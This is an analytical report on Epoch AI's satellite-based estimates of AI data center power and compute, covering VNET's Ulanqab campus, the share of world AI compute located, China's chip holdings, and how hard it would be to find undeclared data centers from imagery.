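Three months is a reasonable guess, since Building 1 at Horinger was running within 107 days of first looking complete. But Epoch AI had moving fans and vapour as evidence at Horinger and mentions no such signs at Ulanqab, so the Ulanqab dates are based only on the three-month rule.

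A longer fit-out would hardly change the current total, because Building 4 would have opened in June 2026 even if fit-out took nine months. But it could change the estimated chip type, because Epoch AI matches each opening date to the chips on sale a few months earlier.

The only other published date comes from Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), which reports that the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab cluster has been running since October 2024. That date is very unlikely to refer to these buildings, because Epoch AI saw five of them still under construction, without finished roofs, in a February 2025 image. VNET may have an older site in the city, or the date may refer to an earlier milestone.

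The total excludes Building 3. Its final roof went on at about the same time as Building 4's, but Epoch AI did not count it as operational in March 2026 and gives no reason. If it has opened since and is about as large as the average of the other four, the campus has roughly 276 MW.

### What power can and cannot show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's objection from late 2024 applies fully to a site like this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they considered it difficult to determine the type of chip, the number of chips and the amount of power a site consumes from satellite images.

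The usual reply is that power limits compute. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains that researchers can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its compute from its power. This partly answers the objection about power, because the images show how much power a site could use, though not how much it is using.

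However, the reply provides only an upper limit, because an empty hall has the same chillers as a full one. The limit depends on the chip. Epoch AI also concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or what share they use.

Epoch AI's estimates show how strongly a site's compute depends on its chips. The table shows how much compute Ulanqab's 221 MW would support at the ratios of compute to IT power estimated for several sites.

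| Site and chips | H100e per MW | Compute of 221 MW at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Building 6, Ascend 950DT (projection) | 275 | 61,000 H100e |
| Horinger, running buildings, mostly Ascend 910C | 480 | 105,000 H100e |
| Ulanqab, Ascend 910C (assumed) | 560 | 123,000 H100e |
| Google Omaha, several generations of Google chips | 840 | 186,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Nvidia B200 | 1,240 | 273,000 H100e |

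The Omaha figure is an average over very different buildings, with about 510 H100e per megawatt in the first and 1,400 in the third.

The estimates of compute per megawatt also differ between the two Chinese campuses. Buildings 4 and 5 at Horinger hold only 910Cs, according to Epoch AI, and have about 484 H100e per megawatt. At Ulanqab, the same chip is supposed to provide about 15 percent more per megawatt. That is close to the 14 percent that Epoch AI's chip model adds for networking and other equipment, so one of the two calculations may have left out that equipment. At Horinger's rate, Ulanqab would have 107,000 H100e instead of 123,000.

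### Combining the errors

The error in the power estimate comes on top of the uncertainty about the chip. Epoch AI's 80 percent margin, a factor of 1.4, gives 158 to 309 MW for Ulanqab. Combining the lower power with Horinger's compute per megawatt, and the higher power with Google Omaha's, gives:

158 MW × 480 H100e per MW ≈ 75,000 H100e

309 MW × 840 H100e per MW ≈ 260,000 H100e

This is an illustration, not a confidence interval. VNET's customers probably don't have Google's chips, so Omaha only stands in for hardware better than Huawei's. The two errors are also unlikely to both be at their extremes in the same direction. If they are independent, and the range from 480 to 840 is also treated as an 80 percent range, the combined range is about 90,000 to 220,000 H100e.

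Even the wider range does not account for empty racks. Epoch AI mentions no reduction for rack occupancy at Ulanqab. Applying the 76 percent occupancy rate it used at Horinger would cut the estimate to 168 MW and about 93,000 H100e.

The upper end of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Horinger is 3.9 times the lower end, compared with 3.5 times for the illustrative Ulanqab range. A proper interval for Ulanqab should be wider than the illustrative range, because the chips' owner and maker are known at Horinger but not at Ulanqab.

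### What chips a customer in China could get

Nvidia can't legally sell its most capable chips in China, and Huawei's Ascend line is one of the main domestic alternatives, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. That makes the bottom rows of the table improbable, though a Chinese company could still have Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened or obtained by other routes.

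Knowing that the chips are 910Cs would lower the top of the illustrative range from 260,000 to about 172,000 H100e and hardly change the bottom, cutting the range's width by nearly half. Knowing the exact power but not the chip would leave a range of 105,000 to 186,000 H100e.

Chip supply only weakly tests the assumption. If each 910C equals 0.76 H100e, the campus would hold about 162,000 of them, or 18 percent of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026. That is a large share for one landlord's campus, but not impossible for a customer as big as ByteDance.

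### Who rents the halls?

The evidence for ByteDance is circumstantial. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* lists it with Alibaba, Apple, Huawei and the video platform Kuaishou among the companies that have come to Ulanqab. Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım* reports early talks between ByteDance and local data center suppliers about another 5 to 6 GW in the city. This suggests ByteDance is willing to rent there, but the report doesn't name VNET among the suppliers.

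VNET has described the campus as meant for large language models, including training them. That fits ByteDance, which develops its own models, but it would also fit several other Chinese companies.

A site visit might not settle the question either. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* reports that CNN's reporters saw the names of Huawei, Kuaishou and VNET on buildings in the Bayin industrial park in Ulanqab. Huawei probably uses the buildings that carry its name, but VNET is a landlord, so its name doesn't show who uses a building.

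The tenant also matters for the compute estimate, because if the owner's identity is speculative, any inference about chips from that owner's purchases is too. Epoch AI nevertheless gives the 910C as its estimate without a similar warning.

### VNET's accounts and the opening dates

VNET, which is listed on Nasdaq, reports every quarter how many megawatts it has in service and how many its customers use. These totals cover the whole company, and individual sites appear under codes such as "N-OR Campus 02A", with no city given. The reports are still a useful check on Epoch AI's dates.

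According to Epoch AI, the Ulanqab campus grew by 183 MW between the end of September and the end of December 2025, from 38 to 221 MW. VNET (2026) reported that capacity in service across its wholesale business, which rents large blocks of space to big customers, rose by only 106 MW in the same three months, from 783 to 889 MW. The capacity those customers used rose by 41 MW, from 582 to 623 MW.

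If Building 1 was full in September and all of the increase was at Ulanqab, customers were using about 79 MW there at the end of the year, a little over a third of Epoch AI's figure. At Epoch AI's compute per megawatt, that would be about 44,000 H100e.

The gap narrowed in 2026. According to Pulse 2.0's *Wholesale Data Center Revenue Jumps 29% As Capacity In Service Reaches 1,007MW*, VNET's wholesale customers were using 744 MW by the end of June, 162 MW more than nine months earlier. The Ulanqab campus could have been using up to 200 MW by then, but only if use at VNET's other sites had barely grown.

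The gap could have other explanations. VNET reports net changes, so a customer leaving another site would hide growth at Ulanqab. The later buildings may have taken in some servers before they looked finished. VNET may also rate its halls below what their chillers could support, in which case the cooling model includes spare equipment. VNET doesn't specify in the release whether its megawatts are IT power. If they are total facility power, the gap is even larger.

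The simplest explanation is that customers fill halls more slowly than Epoch AI assumes, and VNET's contract figures support this. At the end of 2025, customers had signed for 95 percent of the wholesale capacity in service (848 MW) but were using only 70 percent of it. Most of the unused capacity was therefore already under contract.

Sites that VNET classes as still filling up were 31.7 percent used. Applying that rate to Ulanqab would give 70 MW, but the rate is biased low for a new site. VNET puts every wholesale data center that is less than 80 percent used in this group, so new buildings that fill quickly drop out of the average.

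VNET's financial accounts could eventually reveal something about the tenant as well. US accounting rules require companies to disclose the share of revenue from any customer that accounts for 10 percent or more, but not the customer's name. If one unnamed customer's share of VNET's revenue grew as the Ulanqab buildings filled, that would at least suggest that the campus has one dominant tenant.

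### The projection to 700 MW

Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, when nine buildings should be running. Its explanation fits that date poorly. It expects the four western buildings to take about two years from land clearing, which began in late 2024, so they would open around the end of 2026, but it expects the nine-building section to be fully operational only in late 2027 or early 2028.

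The eastern buildings are the precedent for these dates. Epoch AI says each took roughly a year from clearing to operation, but in its own timeline Building 1 took 15 months and Building 2 took 19.

The extra 479 MW exceeds the 452 MW of wholesale capacity that VNET had under construction across all its locations at the end of 2025, of which customers had signed for 156 MW. Even if all of that construction had been in Ulanqab, the campus would reach only 673 MW, though VNET can start more buildings before late 2027. Epoch AI's projection appears to come from counting or extrapolating cooling equipment.

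Money is less of an obstacle to the 479 MW expansion than Epoch AI's cost model implies. The model assumes construction costs of $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so 479 MW would cost about $5.7 billion, or 40 billion yuan. VNET plans to invest 10 to 12 billion yuan across all its sites in 2026, and at that pace the expansion would take more than three years. But the social media company RedNote is planning a 600 MW data center in Ulanqab for about 15 billion yuan, excluding chips, according to Ekonomim. At that price per megawatt, 479 MW would cost about 12 billion yuan, roughly what VNET plans to invest in 2026.

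The compute projection assumes that the new buildings will have the same compute per megawatt as the old ones, but Huawei's customers are already moving to the Ascend 950 series. With 950DT chips at the rate Epoch AI uses for Horinger, the additional 479 MW would support about 131,000 H100e. The campus would then reach about 254,000 H100e with the same number of chillers, about a third less than the projected 388,000.

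### Dozens of similar buildings

VNET's campus is one of many in Ulanqab, which had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, most of them for AI, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). An official told Global Times that 22 were under construction in a single development zone. The Standard reports that more than thirty data centers are visible from the road in that zone.

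An analyst can count the chillers on all of these buildings and still not know who is using the buildings. Where the buildings stand close together, as in the Bayin park, the analyst may not even be able to tell which substation or row of generators belongs to which company.

Electricity statistics limit estimates for the whole group. Caixin Global reports that data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85 percent from a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW over 4,344 hours for all data centers in Ulanqab combined, including cooling.

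At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 for non-hyperscalers, VNET's 221 MW of IT power would need 309 MW in total. If the campus drew 60 to 80 percent of that on average, it would have used about 185 to 250 MW, a fifth to a quarter of the city's consumption. That share is plausible but high for one campus among so many, which is another small reason to suspect that the halls weren't full.

The timing of the city's consumption also fits a slow fit-out. The 85 percent increase implies about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2025, and Global Times reports 4.3 billion for the full year. If the two sources count the same facilities, consumption was flat through 2025 and nearly doubled in early 2026. Epoch AI's dates for VNET imply that most of the new load reached the grid in the last two months of 2025, though a single campus can't determine the city's total.

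The reported plans are far larger than anything running today:

| Company | Reported capacity in Ulanqab | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5–6 GW | Early talks with suppliers; handover in early 2028 |
| Envision | 2 GW | Company statement; planned total |
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW | Unnamed sources; partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 |
| RedNote | 600 MW | Press report |

Adding these figures together could count the same building twice if some projects are listed by owner and others by user. ByteDance is negotiating with companies that build data centers for others, so part of its 5 to 6 GW could also appear in a landlord's plans.

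The case of the AI developer DeepSeek shows how little a capacity figure can reveal about compute. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) mentions one of the few clues from the company, an advertisement for a data center maintenance engineer based in Ulanqab. The advertisement suggests that DeepSeek will have equipment in the city, but it does not identify the building.

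DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its Inner Mongolia site. According to TechNode, the chips are for running its models, not for training. At about half an H100e each, they amount to roughly 81,000 H100e. At 1.8 kW per chip, a figure derived from Epoch AI's data for Building 6 at Horinger, they would need about 285 MW, well short of a gigawatt.

Suppose DeepSeek finishes cooling equipment for 1 GW of IT power and an analyst knows nothing about the chips. The site would have about 557,000 H100e if it were filled with 910Cs at the Ulanqab rate, about 274,000 if it were filled with 950DTs, and 81,000 if it held only the chips in the reported order. It would look the same from above in all three cases, although the highest figure is about seven times the lowest.

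## How much of the world's AI compute Epoch AI has located

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that analysts had tied 46 percent of the world's AI compute to known sites, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate for a single site can be wrong by a factor of several when nobody knows which chips it holds, as at Ulanqab. Adding up many sites averages out some of these errors, and the total can be compared with the number of AI chips in the world.

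### Known sites divided by chip sales

The calculation is a single division:

Located share = compute at known sites ÷ compute of all AI chips sold

The share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI has located is the total of the compute estimates in its database of sites, divided by a world total from its Chip Sales database. The world total is based on estimates of how many AI chips the main designers have supplied to all buyers. Both totals count each chip at its peak 8-bit speed, so an error in a chip's speed largely cancels out, but an error in the number of chips does not.

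The copy of the database that Globaia (2026) made on 4 September 2026 adds up to 13.9 million H100e. On 16 September, Epoch AI reported that it had located 44 percent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. If the database hardly changed in between, the world had about 32 million H100e, of which nearly 18 million had not been located.

Some of those 18 million were never eligible for the database. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, but the sales total includes their chips. It also includes chips that have burned out or gone into storage, and chips in transit unless Epoch AI subtracts them, which its phrase "deployed AI computing capacity" suggests it does. The stock grew from roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 32 million in September, or 1.5 million a month. Epoch AI assumes a one-quarter delay between sale and use, so some 4 million H100e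 would have been on their way to a data center. Without them, the September share would be about 50 percent.

### Why the interval is so wide

Errors at single sites are a small part of the uncertainty in the total. Epoch AI's margin for one site's IT power is a factor of 1.4. If the errors at 99 sites were independent, most would cancel, and the total would probably be off by less than 10 percent, even with a few very large sites. The published interval is much wider, from a third below the central value to 70 percent above it.

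Most of the width of the range must therefore come from errors that many sites share, or from the sales estimate. Epoch AI assumes that the halls at almost every site are full. If they were on average 76 percent full, the rate it applies at Horinger, the located share would fall from 46 to 35 percent. Epoch AI also assigns chips by owner and date, so a wrong guess about what Google or Microsoft was installing in one quarter affects every site that company opened around then. If the sales estimate were 30 percent too high, the located share would rise to 60 percent.

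Sales are probably hardest to estimate for Google and Amazon. Unlike Nvidia, they design chips mainly for their own data centers, so they have little chip sales revenue on which to base an estimate.

### From 13 sites to 99

| Date | Sites in the database | Located share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | about 15% |
| 4 August 2026 | 75 | not given |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
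| 3 December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The 15 percent was probably the share of the world's AI compute at the 13 sites Epoch AI had located. TechSpot described it as the share at sites too obscure for Epoch AI to find. That is almost certainly backwards, because 13 sites can't have held 85 percent of the total if 86 sites held 44 percent ten months later.

Epoch AI started with only the largest American sites and later added smaller and foreign ones, so the increase in its share from 15 to 44 percent reflects both better searching and real construction. Globaia's copy of the database can be used to roughly separate the two. The sites known in September held at most 6.9 million H100e at the start of 2026, about a third of the world's stock at that time. This is an upper bound because Globaia interpolates between dated observations, which credits sites with some compute before they opened. Finding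 sites that already existed therefore explains up to 18 points of the rise, and at least 11 points come from known sites growing faster than the world's stock of chips.

The last increase, from 44 to 46 percent, is small compared with the uncertainty interval, but it isn't necessarily noise. An error in the chip sales estimate would affect both values similarly, so the change is more certain than either value. Adding thirteen sites raised the share by only two points because the total stock of chips was also growing.

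### How a site gets into the database

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from written sources, such as the New York Times report on Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. It learned of one Crusoe site from Aterio, a data provider. It finds some sites by accident, as when its analysts were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park and found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

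This search method favours sites that somebody has written about, sites near others that analysts have already studied, and sites where local governments put permits online, because Epoch AI often gets a precise address from a permit. All three conditions often hold in the United States. In a country with fewer public documents, an equally large site is less likely to enter the database, and its estimate will be worse if it does.

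Size matters even more, since Epoch AI warns that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. At the average of about 1,050 H100e per megawatt in Globaia's copy, the 18 million unlocated H100e would need roughly 17 GW of IT power, or about 340 sites of 50 MW. That number is plausible, because SemiAnalysis follows more than 5,000 data centers of all kinds. Secret sites therefore aren't needed to explain the unlocated half of the world's compute.

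Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its map more balanced. Globaia's copy of the database includes a 42 MW site in Norway and a 41 MW site in Melbourne. The lower threshold makes the database more useful for comparing countries, but it also makes the number of sites a poor measure of a country's position. Compute is a better measure because small sites add little to it.

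### Five Chinese sites among 99

The United States has the most sites on Epoch AI's map, including the five largest. Epoch AI lists 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. The largest site, Colossus 2, has 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power, 300 MW more than Epoch AI estimated earlier in the autumn.

At least five running sites are in China. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and from the entry for VNET's campus.

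| Site | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| Huawei, Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 270 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 118 MW | 48,000 H100e | 410 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 190 |
| Total | 875 MW | 337,000 H100e | 385 |

These five sites have 5.6 percent of the 15.7 GW in the database but only about 2 percent of its compute, because their chips provide less compute per megawatt. The fifth-largest American site has more than twice the compute of all five combined. Zhangbei has the least compute per megawatt because Epoch AI assumes that it uses Nvidia's H20, whose peak speed Nvidia cut to about 15 percent of an H100's to comply with American export rules.

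The Chinese total depends heavily on which chips Epoch AI assumes each site holds. On 6 November, it cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after replacing most of the Ascend 910C chips in its assumptions with Nvidia H20s and other types of Huawei chip. Its power estimate for the site barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Together with a smaller cut at Horinger, the change lowered the five-site total by 13 percent in a day.

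Opening dates add to the uncertainty. In an image of Zhangbei from 23 December 2025, some chillers appeared to have snow in their fan openings, which running chillers would have melted. Epoch AI still expected the affected buildings, which account for half of the site's compute, to be running by 3 January.

An earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found about 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The two datasets count different things, so the fall from 15 to 2 percent doesn't mean that Chinese capacity has shrunk. The older one could include clusters without a published address, and Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the public version of that kind of data, keeps the Chinese entries private to protect the sources. Epoch AI's researchers may therefore know of more capacity than the public map shows.

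### How many chips China holds

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up every route by which Chinese companies get chips:

| Route | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases abroad | 460,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1,100,000 |
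| Rented from data centers abroad | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models. ChinaTalk still says its estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Rented chips have to be excluded from any comparison with sites in China. Some may be in the database under another country, since it includes two sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where ChinaTalk places a large cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance. The other three routes add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China, and the five known sites there hold 19 percent of that. Epoch AI has located 46 percent of AI compute worldwide.

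The true figure for China is probably lower than 19 percent, because ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The site estimates run until November.

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of China's compute, and estimates the number in two ways. The first uses evidence from the export side, where indictments and press investigations allege nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. It reduces that total to account for false or overstated allegations, then assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion, with a median of 25 percent, which gives about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in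 a year and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gives about 700,000.

Epoch AI then combines the two results into an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with nine or ten times for each method alone. The combined interval is narrower because Epoch AI averages separate random draws from the two methods, which treats their errors as unrelated. But the two sets of evidence share several cases, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

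Trade statistics are another check on the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The largest smuggling indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers with about 141,000 H100e of compute. At the same price per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e. This is evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't support the median estimate of 660,000 H100e.

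### What the gap can mean

The locations of about 1.5 million H100e in China are unknown. Smuggling can't explain most of this gap. Even without smuggled chips, legal purchases and Chinese production would come to about 1.36 million H100e, and Epoch AI would have located a quarter of them.

Ordinary gaps in coverage probably explain much more. Ulanqab has 84 data center projects but only two of the five known Chinese sites. Small sites would also hold many chips. Epoch AI cites a dealer whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another who described an order for 2,000. At 1.45 kW per H100, 2,000 chips need about 3 MW, so a company could put them in an existing data center without adding cooling equipment that an analyst would notice.

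Some of the missing compute may be at sites Epoch AI has already located. For example, Epoch AI assumes that VNET's campus has Huawei chips. If the tenants there had Nvidia B200s instead, the gap would shrink by a tenth. The campus could also hold less compute than estimated, since customers may have filled only part of the halls.

The estimate of holdings could also be too high, because ChinaTalk counts chips sold, including any that have failed or are waiting in warehouses. The comparison shows that the public map of China is much less complete than the map of the world, but it can't show where the missing chips are or whether anyone is hiding them.

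### Which precision do official totals use?

Chinese authorities publish national totals in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. An H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and about 30 times slower on 32-bit ones. The same official number can therefore mean very different amounts of compute:

| Official figure | If 8-bit | If 16-bit | If 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 EFLOPS, national target for 2025 | 152,000 H100e | 303,000 H100e | 4.5 million H100e |
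| 788 EFLOPS, national total, June 2025 | 398,000 H100e | 796,000 H100e | 11.8 million H100e |
| 1,590 EFLOPS, national total, end of 2025 | 803,000 H100e | 1.6 million H100e | 24 million H100e |
| 277 EFLOPS, reported for Inner Mongolia | 140,000 H100e | 280,000 H100e | 4.1 million H100e |

Official figures use different numerical precisions. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 300 EFLOPS target in 32-bit terms. That target covers all national computing, so it presumably includes ordinary servers and shouldn't be converted to AI chips. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* gives the 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit terms.

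The figure for the end of 2025 comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. A reader cited the speech under ChinaTalk's article but didn't give the figure's numerical precision. Chip counts can narrow down the precision. At 32 bits, the figure would exceed the world's stock of AI compute at the time. At 8 bits, it would be well below the 1.36 million H100e that China got without smuggling. At 16 bits, it comes to 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside the country.

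If both figures are 16-bit, the national total doubled in six months, and the added 800,000 H100e would be nearly half of everything ChinaTalk counts inside China. That increase is surprisingly large, but officials may have surveyed more data centers the second time. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit figures would also produce a doubling, but it would mean China added almost no compute in half a year of heavy buying, so the 16-bit reading remains more likely.

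Horinger and the two Ulanqab campuses, the known sites in Inner Mongolia, hold about 252,000 H100e. If the region's official total of 277 EFLOPS were measured at 8-bit precision, these three sites would have almost twice that total. At 16-bit precision they fit within it, and national practice also suggests that the total is a 16-bit figure.

But only 28,000 H100e would be left for all the other AI data centers in Inner Mongolia, including the dozens of other projects in Ulanqab. Either the regional survey missed a lot, or Epoch AI's estimates for the three sites are too high, perhaps because customers haven't filled VNET's halls. The date of the official figure also matters, because the first buildings at Horinger and VNET's campus had only about 40,000 H100e between them in July 2025, and a total from that time would be consistent with either precision.

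### The reported gigawatt at Z.AI

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer, had started up a 1 GW data center that runs entirely on Chinese chips. If the site were full, 1 GW of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, more than all five known Chinese sites combined.

Limited chip supply makes it unlikely that the site is full. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at around 812,000 AI chips. At about 1.5 kW per chip, as at Horinger, 1 GW would need about 670,000 chips, or four fifths of that year's shipments, for a single customer. If the gigawatt is total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 lowers the need to about 480,000 chips, still more than half of shipments. Tom's Hardware concludes that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can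 make the chips to fill it.

No published image-based estimate confirms the site. Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites doesn't include it, although a running data center with 1 GW of IT power would rank third in its database, between New Carlisle and Abilene, and one with 1 GW of total facility power would rank fourth. The report could describe planned capacity, a grid connection or several sites added together. Once someone publishes a location, analysts could use images to check the report, because a gigawatt of computers would need more than four times the cooling capacity of Horinger's three running buildings.

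## Could undeclared data centers be found from above

Every site in the cases so far had appeared in an announcement, a permit or a news story before anyone measured it. A government checking another country's compliance with an AI agreement would also have to find undeclared sites. An accurate cooling model doesn't help with that, because analysts can apply it only to a site they have already located.

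Even Epoch AI starts from written leads, and its analysts use AI tools to search for more. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects that operate for as long as possible under holding companies such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still found more than 500 planned sites, with no public list to start from.

### What a search of a whole country would take

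Commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres in high resolution every day, but a human analyst can review only about 100 a day, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. China and the United States each cover roughly 9.5 million square kilometres, so checking either country once would take 95,000 working days, or about 380 analysts for a year. New images would cost about $275 million at SkyWatch's lowest price. If built-up land made up 3 percent of the area, a dozen analysts could check it in a year with about $8 million of images. But they would miss anything built on newly cleared rural land, where Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi.

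Software could do the first pass over the imagery. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide using software trained on examples from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. It uses a second model to filter out false positives, and turning such output into usable data takes considerable labor, according to the paper. Data centers would be harder to detect because they vary by company and country and can look like warehouses, while wind turbines look much the same everywhere.

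Nuclear facilities are a closer comparison. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, Shields and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory on an image classifier for facilities in the nuclear lifecycle. The work combines the classifier with "explainability" methods, which generally show what in an image led to a result, and with change detection, which compares images of the same place over time. Both would be useful for data centers. For example, an analyst could quickly dismiss an alarm if an explainability method showed that the software had reacted to a car park.

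### A classifier that missed four sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its estimate of what satellites can find on a single open analysis, a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published on GitHub in 2025. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 1.2, 0.5, 3.2 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

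Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, so the test included none between 3.2 and 10 MW. Detection could start to work well below 10 MW. Missing all four is also consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a detection rate of up to about 50 percent for small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW, so the perfect score there is hard to interpret. If Clymer tested 30 large sites and found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent. The sample must also have consisted of known data centers, and sites their owners want to keep secret may look different.

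Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate for the classifier. That rate matters more than the hit rate in a search, because a country has far more ordinary buildings than data centers.

### Why small sites blend in

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the misses by the cooling equipment, and compare three sizes of site:

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
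|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Very large buildings; 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices; 3% of US commercial buildings, with 19% of the floor space, have central chillers |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12 m container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar packaged units |

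They reason that large cooling-tower plants are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and that a site of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres. A row of towers next to such a small building would be unusual.

The real boundary is probably more gradual, because large AI sites often use air-cooled chillers too. Epoch AI estimates that the 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025 could remove 200 MW of heat, or about 1.65 MW each. A 10 MW site with the same units would need six or seven chillers, and a 1 MW site would need one. Six chillers are unusual for a small building, but a large hospital could have that many.

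The amount of cooling relative to the size of the building is a better clue than the type of equipment. Abilene, New Carlisle and Fairwater have 2.3 to 3.3 kW of IT power per square metre of floor, while an ordinary office needs roughly 0.1 kW of cooling per square metre. At those densities a 10 MW site would need 3,000 to 4,300 square metres, more than Koopmanschap and Barten assume, but its cooling would still look unusually large for the building. A small data center inside a larger factory or warehouse would be harder to spot because its chillers would look proportionate to the whole building. The test would also fail at any size for the few sites without visible cooling, such as New Carlisle.

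The threshold is also measured in power rather than compute, so more compute fits below it as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's figures imply that 10 MW of IT power supports about 4,800 H100e with Huawei's chips at Horinger and 12,400 H100e with Nvidia's B200s at Abilene. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* extrapolates trends in chip efficiency and estimates that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW. At that efficiency, 10 MW would support about 36,000 H100e. A site of 10,000 H100e would need 2.7 MW, less than the largest of the four sites that Clymer's software missed.

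### How false alarms swamp a search

Suppose a country has a million buildings with roofs of at least 2,000 square metres. Of these, 300 are data centers above 10 MW, and the government has declared all but five. The software detects all 300 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,700 buildings. The perfect hit rate matches what Clymer's software achieved on the large sites in his test, and the other numbers are assumptions.

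Inspectors can strike the 295 declared sites off the list at once. That leaves five hidden data centers and about 10,000 false alarms, so only one flagged building in 2,000 is a real find. Better software helps a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hidden sites on the list | Chance that a flagged building is hidden data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
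| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 5 | 1 in 21 |

Reviewing the images again would be feasible even in the worst case, since three analysts spending half an hour per building could check 10,000 buildings in a year. But someone would have to visit the buildings that analysts couldn't rule out from images. If those were 5 percent of the false alarms, 500 would remain, and few governments would accept that many foreign inspections to find five data centers.

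The search works much worse for small sites. If 3 percent of five million commercial buildings have a central chiller, as in the United States, flagging every one that does produces a list of 150,000. If 20 hidden sites of about 1 MW exist and the software can detect chillers at half of them, one flagged building in 15,000 is a hidden data center.

Bitcoin mines are a special kind of false alarm because they are halls full of computers with large cooling and power equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with an estimated total of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A classifier that flagged them would be working properly, but an inspector would still have to find out which chips were inside.

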